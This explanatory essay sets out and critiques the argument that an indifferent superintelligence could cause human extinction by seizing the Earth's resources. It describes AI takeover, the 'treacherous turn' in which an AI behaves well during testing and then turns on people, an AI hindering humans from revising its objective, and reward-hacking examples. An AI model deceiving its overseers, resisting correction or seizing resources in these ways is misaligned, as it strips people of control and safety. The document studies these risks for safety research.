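# Why a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity as a side effect: the argument from resource seizure

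## The argument in five premises, and where it came from

The argument from resource seizure concludes that an AI far more capable than any human could cause human extinction without hating anyone or planning to kill. It would use the Earth's land, water, metals and sunlight for its own ends, and people would die because they need the same resources. The argument belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might do great harm and how to prevent it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

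In the argument from resource seizure, human deaths are a side effect that neither the AI nor anyone else aims at. Other arguments about AI and extinction involve deliberate killing, for instance by a terrorist who gets an AI's help in designing a weapon, or by an AI that attacks people because they might switch it off.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task, including science, engineering and strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long used the word in roughly this sense. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was capable in only one narrow domain. He also excluded companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) instead defines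 superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This definition partly assumes that a superintelligence could win a war against humanity, whereas Bostrom's describes the quality of a mind and leaves open what that mind could do against billions of people.

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach a final goal. For someone saving up for a flight to see a sister, the visit is a final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Resources are matter, energy, land, computing hardware and anything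 else an agent can use to pursue a goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online companion to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, compares such agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all stop for fuel.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) warns in *The Superintelligent Will* that this does not imply engineers could easily give a superintelligence whichever goal they liked.

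A takeover happens when AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against the will of humans. An AI that seized the whole Earth would have carried out a takeover.

Seizing resources takes effort now and brings gains later, so its appeal depends on how much an agent values later gains. The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one unit of gain in the next period is worth today. A gain of size G that arrives n periods from now is worth γⁿ × G today. Suppose a power plant would yield one unit of value every period forever, starting with the next. Its value today is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up at most 1 unit of value today to get the plant, while a more patient agent with a factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 99.

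Bostrom points out that an impatient agent would not necessarily stop expanding, even though the speed of light limits how fast it gains territory and discounting exponentially shrinks the value of later gains. Discounting also shrinks the value of the resources needed to send a probe in the distant future, by the same factor as the gain from sending it, so the balance between the two stays roughly the same.

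### The five premises

Authors have put the argument in many ways and often left steps unspoken. Set out in full, it concerns a superintelligence that is able to prevail over humanity, and it runs:

1. The AI's final goals give human survival no weight, for or against.
2. More matter and energy serve those goals, with no early limit.
3. Taking resources is cheaper for the AI than trading for them or sharing them.
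4. The AI's sole use of the Earth's resources makes the planet unliveable for people.
5. Nothing else gives the AI sufficient reason to spare them.

Conclusion: people die, though nobody wished it.

The first premise is that the AI is indifferent to human survival. This alone doesn't make it dangerous, since a pocket calculator is indifferent too. The second premise is that the AI wants resources, which gives it a motive to expand, and the third is that resources are easy to take from their present owners. People might still live on whatever remained, so the fourth premise is that the AI has exclusive control, meaning that it can use a resource and keep everyone else from using it. The fifth is that the AI has no other reason to keep people alive, such as finding them useful or fearing how some other powerful party would react.

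The premise about an unliveable planet is mainly about people's surroundings rather than their bodies. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* mentions both, saying that humans "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" (quoted in the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) and depend for survival on many more resources nearby. The argument doesn't require an AI to harvest people for their atoms, though that picture has stuck in the public mind. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, observes that taking the Sun would be enough to make the Earth unliveable. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of collectors that captures most of its light, the Earth would freeze.

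### An AI that calculates

An AI whose only goal was to run one kind of calculation as many times as possible would need chips, electricity and cooling. It would judge outcomes only by the number of completed runs, so if that number were the same, it would rate a world with eight billion people and a world with none as equally good (premise 1). Each additional data centre would let it complete more runs, and no total would be enough (premise 2). People own the building sites, mines and power plants it would need. The AI could pay for them, but whatever it paid with, such as electricity or its machines' labour, could have gone into more runs, and it would be strong enough to seize them using less (premise 3). Its data centres and generators would spread over farmland, and their cooling would drain the rivers. Nearly all the electricity would end up as waste heat, warming the air until crops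 failed and the people who lived on them starved (premise 4). By then robots would do all the repairs, so the AI would lose nothing when its last human technician died, and nobody would be left who could punish it (premise 5). It would have completed more runs than it otherwise could have.

The story covers only briefly the two questions that critics press hardest: why the AI would not trade with people, and why it would not leave them one habitable area if doing so would take almost none of its resources.

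### What the argument takes for granted

The argument is about what would follow if someone built a superintelligence able to defeat humanity. The five premises don't show that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that one could defeat humanity. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still think extinction unlikely, because they believe that no such AI will ever exist or that people would stop it in time.

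Careful reconstructions of Bostrom's version state the assumption as a separate premise. The philosopher John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, lists it first: the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes a premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. A separate literature makes the case for such a premise. For example, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and could then win if they acted together.

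Danaher also considers an objection that disputes Bostrom's conclusion rather than his premises. According to this objection, developers would notice a dangerous system because they test their systems in confined settings before release, as the makers of self-driving cars do. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently clever AI with unwelcome goals would behave well during testing in order to be released. It would reveal its goals only once human opposition no longer mattered. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

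Danaher finds the treacherous turn plausible on its face but thinks it has troubling implications. If safe and unsafe AIs would both behave well, then no amount of good behaviour can rule out danger, and nobody can be certain that a dangerous AI does not already exist. Danaher suspects that Bostrom would in practice give some weight to a large body of reassuring evidence, though the relevant chapter does not say so. In the resource seizure argument, the treacherous turn explains how an indifferent AI might get past its makers, but not whether they would make one.

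### From a maths problem to a general thesis

An early version of the calculating AI predates the famous story about paperclips. In the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system, including humanity, into computing hardware. Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the scenario at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests that the idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) briefly described much the same scenario, in which the solar system becomes "a giant calculating device" and the person who asked the question dies. He added that this assumed an AI with the power to do it.

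Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper. He imagines a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The superintelligence converts first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

In these early versions, the danger comes from the particular goal, so a reader could conclude that a more sensible team would avoid it by picking a harmless one. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued against this conclusion. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot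 that only wants to play chess. It too would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and its desire to play chess would give it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

Omohundro's claim was criticised for being sweeping. Richard Loosemore, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), was surprised that anyone would make categorical statements about the behaviour of future systems when the technology was still so immature. More specifically, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writes that if others have resources, such systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", but does not say when an AI would prefer the other methods to trade. The premise that taking resources uses up less than trading for them would explain when, but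 it needs its own supporting argument.

The best-known sentence in the debate also dates from 2008. In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves its victims, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The surrounding passage describes an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed. Yudkowsky argued that such a rearrangement would be fatal unless the AI considered its effect on living things when choosing it.

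Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the argument its present structure by separating the orthogonality thesis from the instrumental convergence thesis. It also dropped Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. Bostrom remarks that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The paper's closing example, which closely resembles the calculating AI, is a superintelligence that values only computing the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while that served its goal, but would turn on them once it expected to compute more decimals in a world without them.

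The 2014 book added the thesis about the first superintelligence's decisive advantage. In Danaher's reconstruction, the book's conclusion is only that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. To conclude that it *would* do them, one must also show that it would gain more by seizing resources than by trading for them, and that no other consideration would hold it back.

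Soares's 2023 essay is partly a response to people who thought an AI might trade with humanity or leave it alone. Soares grants that the living world holds little energy compared with the Sun, but argues that an indifferent AI would take both as long as harvesting the living world yielded more energy than it used. He argues that trade would last only until the AI could rearrange its human partners' atoms into better partners.

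Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general readership with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online companion, states that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". The AI it describes cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and happy, free, living humans are not the best means to any of them. The paperclip maximiser and the calculating AI are simplifications of this, useful because it is easy to see what they would do with more resources.

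Soares's essay explicitly assumes the AI's indifference without arguing for it. In the discussion beneath it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this leaves out the main point in dispute. He argued that if sparing people would take an AI very few resources, even a faint preference about them, kindly or hostile, would outweigh the gain from taking what they live on. Christiano thought death at the hands of a wholly indifferent AI was possible, but less likely than death in a war between AI systems, during a takeover, or because an AI had preferences that conflicted with human survival.

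## Indifference and malice: goals that give human survival no weight

How much a reader agrees with Christiano depends partly on how they define indifference, because an AI with no feelings about people could still have reasons to kill them on purpose.

### Four ways of dying

A superintelligence could kill people in four ways. It could kill them as a by-product of ruining their habitat. The calculating AI does this when its data centres drain the rivers and heat the air, and its plan would succeed just as well if everybody somehow survived. It could kill them for raw material, taking their bodies apart to use the carbon and water. It could kill them as a precaution, because they stood in its way or might interfere, for example by cutting its power lines. And it could kill them out of hostility, because it valued their deaths or suffering as ends in themselves.

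Bostrom mentions both raw material and precaution in a footnote, writing that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Hostility is not part of the argument from resource seizure, because premise 1 is that the AI gives human survival no weight, and an AI that wanted people dead would give it negative weight. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, and borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the alien shared the artist's attraction to women. Hatred of humanity would be just as odd in a machine that cares only about calculations.

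### Means and side effects

Moral philosophers distinguish harm caused as a means from harm caused as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die. Both may kill the same number of people, but the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, whereas the tactical bomber's would work equally well if the civilians had left town the day before.

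An AI that kills people as a by-product is like the tactical bomber, while one that kills them as a precaution is like the terror bomber, because killing them is its means of stopping them from interfering. Deaths from using people as raw material are harder to classify. The calculating AI would want a person's carbon, not the person's death, and its plan would work just as well if it could extract the carbon and leave the person alive. One could therefore argue that this death is a side effect too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that calling them unintended seems absurd, but there is no agreed rule for identifying which harms these are.

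The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offered a way round the problem. Quinn's test is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its own purpose. If it does, and that involvement harms them, Quinn calls this direct agency, even when the harm itself is of no use to the agent. Taking people apart for their carbon is direct agency, but draining a river they depend on isn't, because the AI has no use for the people. By this test, only death as a by-product is strictly a side effect. An AI that used people as raw material or killed them as a precaution would be acting on them deliberately, though without malice.

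Calling a death a side effect does not excuse it. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect permit a harmful side effect only if the good achieved is proportionate to the harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. An indifferent AI would have no reason to look for a less harmful plan, even one that took no extra effort or resources.

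Research by Joshua Knobe found that people are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone steers a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. People might say this driver intended the workman's death, yet deny it of a driver who made the same turn to save five people. An AI that let humanity starve so that it could do more arithmetic resembles the driver who saved the wildflower, so people would be inclined to call it malicious whatever its goals were.

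### Farmland and the anthill

Humans have already done to other species much of what proponents of this argument fear from AI. *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’; Species Extinction Rates ‘Accelerating’* (2019), from the intergovernmental body IPBES, ranks changes in land and sea use as the largest cause of nature's decline worldwide. Crops and livestock take up more than a third of the world's land surface and nearly 75% of its freshwater resources. Between 1980 and 2000, the world lost 100 million hectares of tropical forest, about 42 million of them to cattle ranching in Latin America. Around a million animal and plant species, out of an estimated eight million, now face extinction.

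Robert Watson (2019), who chaired IPBES, told the US Congress that land use change consists mainly of turning native habitats into the farmland needed to feed the world. When ranchers clear forest, tree frogs die as a by-product, and few ranchers do it because they dislike the frogs. The second cause on the IPBES list, the direct exploitation of organisms, corresponds to death as raw material, since people catch fish and fell trees to use them.

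An AI would probably gain little by using people as raw material. IPBES estimates that humanity extracts about 60 billion tonnes of materials from the Earth every year. Eight billion people at an average of 50 kilograms weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than 1% of that amount. The resources people live on are worth far more to an expanding AI than the material in their bodies.

Writers on AI often illustrate the point with an anthill in a valley where engineers are building a hydroelectric dam. The engineers have nothing against ants. They want electricity, and the ants drown when the reservoir fills. The engineers could move the anthill at small expense, but no one thinks of paying for that.

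The comparison begins to fail, though, if the valley is the last home of a rare toad, because people might well pay to save it. Governments set up nature reserves, protect watersheds and limit fishing, and citizens campaign for species they will never see. Watson called the loss of biodiversity "a moral issue because we should not destroy it". People also depend on other species in ways that a superintelligence with robots might not depend on people. IPBES estimates, for instance, that pollinator loss puts up to $577 billion worth of crops at risk each year.

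Conservation has had limited success. IPBES found good progress on parts of only four of the 20 international biodiversity targets for 2020, and concluded that the gains from conservation have not stopped massive losses. These losses happened even though people care somewhat about other species, and an indifferent AI would not even set aside reserves. But most of the losses so far are population declines rather than extinctions. People have driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the 16th century, a small share of the total. The human record is good evidence that indifference can do enormous damage without malice, but weaker evidence that the damage would be complete. It is also little help in predicting how an AI that cared even slightly about people would treat them, since that would depend mainly on how much it had to give up to spare them.

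### Would a superintelligence come to care?

A superintelligence need not share the human nature that ranchers and dam builders have in common with conservationists. But many people expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out for itself that human lives matter. If they are right, a superintelligence could not be indifferent to human lives, and premise 1 could never be true.

The orthogonality thesis denies this. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, because the goal only determines how the search ranks plans. Changing the calculating AI's goal to curing malaria would change what it counts as success, but could leave intact its ability to forecast the weather, design chips or outwit an opponent. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory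 to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, an AI could learn everything about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

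A harder version of the objection starts from the premise that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully grasps them is bound to act on them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still plan his week flawlessly around it, and that this skill at planning is what matters for predicting what an agent will do.

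This defence works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A mind blind to moral facts could still build data centres, even if someone reasonably objects that it isn't fully intelligent. The objector would have to show that skill at planning can't grow to superhuman levels unless moral concern grows with it, and the example of Parfit's character gives no reason to think so.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. One of his examples is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward, and its definition works for any reward. Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

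Both versions of the thesis are about what could exist, so they counter the claim that an indifferent superintelligence is impossible, but they don't show that one is likely. Bostrom did address likelihood in 2012, when he claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Companies had not yet begun to build their most capable systems by training them on human writing.

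### How an incomplete objective pushes out what it omits

An AI could also ignore human survival because its makers gave it an incomplete goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically and compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgot to make an exception for food, and starved.

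In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute makes the person better off. Each attribute uses up part of a limited stock of resources, so once that stock is in full use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that objective until no further improvement is possible.

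Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four compete for users' limited attention. The owner puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective because they are easier to measure. The owner's overall benefit rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes go into the objective.

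Their formula for that example also works with two attributes. Let c be the amount of computing in the world and h the amount of habitat fit for people, neither of which can fall below 0. Limited resources keep c² + h² at or below 100. People value both equally, so their well-being is c + h. The AI's objective depends only on c. The world starts with c = 6 and h = 8.

| Computing (c) | Habitat (h) | Human well-being (c + h) |
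|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.54 | 3.00 | 12.54 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

At first people benefit, because they have plenty of habitat and gain more from the extra computing than they lose. Their well-being peaks when the amounts of habitat and computing are equal. After that, each further step harms them, but the AI continues because c is still rising and habitat doesn't appear in its objective. Now suppose that people can't survive on less than 3 units of habitat. The AI passes that point when c reaches 9.54. Taking all the remaining habitat increases its computing by less than 5%, but the AI still takes it because nothing in its objective counts against killing everyone.

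Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main results about such losses. The first, Theorem 1, is that if the world settles into a final state under the robot's optimisation, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute ended above that value. The robot could then lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the world would not have reached its final state.

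Driving an omitted attribute to its floor doesn't always leave people worse off, because they may gain more from the other attributes than they lose. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which they are sure to lose. It requires that, for every level of well-being u, however low, the set of physically possible states of the world at least as good as u is compact. Here that means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any u, any incomplete objective and any attribute it omits, there is some level B such that, if the attribute's floor lies below B, optimisation eventually drives well-being down to u or lower. The theorem also states that this guarantee fails if the set is not compact for some u.

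Changing the two-attribute example shows what happens without compactness. Suppose the resource limit is c + h ≤ 10, so that each unit of habitat converts into one unit of computing. Well-being is still c + h, so the AI can convert all the habitat without making people worse off by their own standards. If habitat had no floor, c could grow forever while h shrank to match, so the set of states with a well-being of at least 9 would be unbounded and therefore not compact. One way to guarantee compactness includes a condition that fits most things people need: the more of an attribute they have, the less they benefit from the resources another unit would take up, until the benefit approaches zero. For example, more computing would do little to make up for losing the last breathable air.

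In the original example, the floor of 0 stops well-being from falling below 10, so the loss is limited. This limit makes little difference to an argument about extinction, because losing all habitat is bad enough, and Theorem 1 is sufficient to establish that outcome. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach their catastrophe without relying on instrumental convergence. The robot need not seek power or foresee any opposition, because competition for resources and an omission from its goal are enough.

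The result depends on the robot optimising a fixed objective without limit, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways of changing this that can prevent the harm. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, then whatever raises its score also benefits people. This is hard to arrange because the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, each revision can guarantee some improvement, until the attributes people care about most all matter equally at the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder people from making the revisions. A superintelligence able to prevail over humanity could hinder them, so this remedy has to be in place before an AI becomes that powerful.

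The model doesn't specify which attributes an objective would omit. A website's owner might well leave out the community's well-being, but human survival is less likely to be forgotten, and an AI that has read most of what people have written would hardly need to be told that people want to survive.

### AI that learns from human writing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. A further premise is that such agents would pursue things like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad thinks the argument relies on two senses of "misaligned". An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be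 misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow governments.

The argument therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad describes two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI treats some forms of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", an AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose that each new data centre is worth 1 unit to an AI and that taking over the Earth would let it build 5,000 more. If the AI valued human survival at a thousandth of a unit, that would be catastrophic underweighting. If it valued human survival at 1,000 units, it would care about people a good deal, but the 5,000 data centres would still outweigh their survival, which would be rapid swamping.

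An indifferent AI is the extreme case of underweighting, because it gives human survival a weight of exactly zero. An AI that gives survival some weight could cause the same deaths through rapid swamping, so premise 1 is stricter than the conclusion requires. But swamping happens only if the AI would have to give up enough of its other goal to spare people. In the example, an AI that could leave people alive by giving up 50 data centres would do so.

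Thorstad doubts that training would produce either kind of misalignment. AI systems have sometimes learned the wrong lesson. One system, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none is nearly as misaligned as the argument requires. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text from nearly every area of human knowledge, and they show a good understanding of morality. Thorstad asked one of them, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

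Thorstad also points out that an agent rarely pursues one goal regardless of its other goals. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with a similar mixture of goals would satisfy neither premise 1 nor the conditions for rapid swamping. Thorstad makes a related case against formal theorems about power-seeking.

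Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he writes that a language model picks likely continuations of a text, and that what is likely depends on the values of the people who wrote its training texts as much as on their knowledge. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, such a model would consider machinery and materials, but it would never propose feeding people into the factory, because almost nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step.

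Heylighen's other argument concerns the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every course of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Living things cope because evolution gave them many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that an AI pursuing only one goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it became dangerous.

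Chess is a poor example for this conclusion. Programs that pursue nothing except winning have beaten the best human players for years. They judge what is relevant to winning by estimating which positions are promising, so they don't have to search every sequence of moves, and those estimates include no concern for the opponent. An intelligent agent does need some way to judge relevance, but it doesn't follow that its judgements must include human ethics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise argue that an AI with many competing habits and no single goal could still seek power if training had selected those habits for being useful. They claim only that this makes the danger credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

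The point about learning values from text is more serious. The usual reply is that understanding human values differs from being moved by them. A con artist may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do and use that understanding to empty her bank account. To predict human writing well, a language model has to learn what people value, but also how murderers talk in crime novels and how generals justified their massacres. Knowledge of all these characters doesn't determine which of them, if any, the finished system will act like. GPT-4o's answer shows that it had learned what a decent agent would say. Thorstad himself grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

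Heylighen's distinction between two kinds of values gives this reply some support. Animals have "inherent values", which their bodies maintain because their survival depends on them. Language models have "acquired preferences", which are learned from outside and activated by context. Heylighen finds this reassuring, because a system with no evolved urge to survive or dominate has no reason to fight people for resources. That is a reason to doubt that an AI would kill out of hostility or something like ambition. But the calculating AI has no such urges either, and it takes the farmland because its goal requires electricity. Heylighen also writes that acquired preferences are less persistent than inherent values and have less force outside interactions with users. If so, the decent values a model displays in conversation might not guide it during years of independent work on a goal someone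 has given it.

None of this means that training on human writing is likely to produce indifference. Developers also reward their models for answers that people approve of, and this may well produce real concern for people. But it would also reward a system that had only learned to predict what people approve of, and as long as people are judging the answers, that system would look the same as one that cared about people.

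## Why more matter and energy would help almost any goal

An AI indifferent to people could still leave them alone if it had no use for the resources they live on. Under Premise 2, it would have a use for them, because more matter and energy would serve its goals, with no early limit. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this premise informally. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of it mathematically, and philosophers have disputed how much the proofs show.

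### What an AI could make from them

With good enough technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it needed, whatever its goal. It could build processors to think faster and for longer, or machines to do the work its goal required. It could make spare parts and backup copies in case of accidents, and defences in case of attack. Bostrom points out that such projects could easily use up the resources of more than one planet.

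Even a goal that seems to need very little gives an agent some reason to want more resources. Omohundro notes that a chess-playing robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use matter from distant stars to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it.

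Most people want more than they need, but few seek unlimited resources. Bostrom argues that an AI might do so even without the desire for status, mates and influence that he suggests drives much human accumulation. The benefit of extra resources depends on what technology can do with them, and better technology would also make them easier to acquire. Once an AI could build a probe that copied itself from the material it found, it could colonise much of the universe by launching just one. Even a slight benefit would then justify expanding.

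Omohundro expects AIs to work hard at getting more out of every joule and atom, but greater efficiency wouldn't remove the motive to acquire more either. If the calculating AI redesigned its chips to complete twice as many runs per joule, it would gain twice as much from each additional joule. It would also have a reason to acquire resources early, since it could then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

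Bostrom notes that an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily may find that expanding isn't worth the resources it takes, and that one that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. He also admits that nobody fully understands what a superintelligence would have reason to do if it suspected that others like it existed. His thesis of instrumental convergence therefore covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. It is a separate question whether more resources would help with a goal that has a definite end point, such as making a fixed number of paperclips.

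### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that one can predict that a capable AI will gather resources without knowing how it will do so. They are answering the common objection that a superintelligence would be too unpredictable for this kind of reasoning. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a player can't predict the program's next move but can confidently predict that it will win. They also offer a mathematical model in support, and concede that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

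The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there. An action may change the region's state, and it may use up resources or yield new ones, which the agent can then spend anywhere. When the agent halts, its score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. It follows whichever plan leads to the highest score.

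In this model, a technique for turning ore into steel is a resource, just as energy and metal are, because it makes new actions available. The model can also represent space travel by including a region that the agent cannot affect until it has used enough resources to get there.

Suppose people live in one of the regions and the agent is indifferent to that region, meaning it values all of the region's possible states equally. A city, a forest and a field of ash would add the same amount to its score. The agent would therefore act there only to raise its score in other regions.

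Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least as many resources as it uses. Making solar panels is an example, since it takes energy but eventually returns more. Let u be the highest score the agent could get from the other regions without taking anything from the human one. The agent is certain to take resources from the human region if there is a cheap lunch there, if it can spare the resources to start, and if the proceeds would let it score more than u elsewhere. A plan that takes nothing from the human region scores at most u in the other regions, and the state of the human region doesn't affect the agent's score, so any such plan scores lower than the one that uses the proceeds.

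Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. If that region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δ, the agent will still take resources from it whenever those resources let it score more than u + Δ elsewhere. This inequality expresses Thorstad's "rapid swamping". In the data centre example, the AI valued human survival at 1,000 units, which is Δ, and taking over would gain it 5,000.

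These theorems establish only that the agent will take at least one action in the human region that yields resources. An AI that put up a single solar panel in the Sahara and otherwise left everyone alone would be consistent with them.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show an agent using up almost everything in a region it doesn't care about. Each region is a row of m bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles the bit. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region the agent doesn't care about.

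A case with two regions of four bits each is small enough to work out by hand. The human region contains 1010, the AI's region contains 0000, and the AI starts with no energy.

| Human bits burned | Most 1s the AI can get in its own region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

If the AI leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to get the energy to change the other two. Burning one human bit lets it keep one of its own, but leaves it without the energy to turn that bit into a 1. Burning a second human bit supplies that energy. The AI therefore gains from every second human bit it burns, and it reaches its maximum only when it has burned the whole human region.

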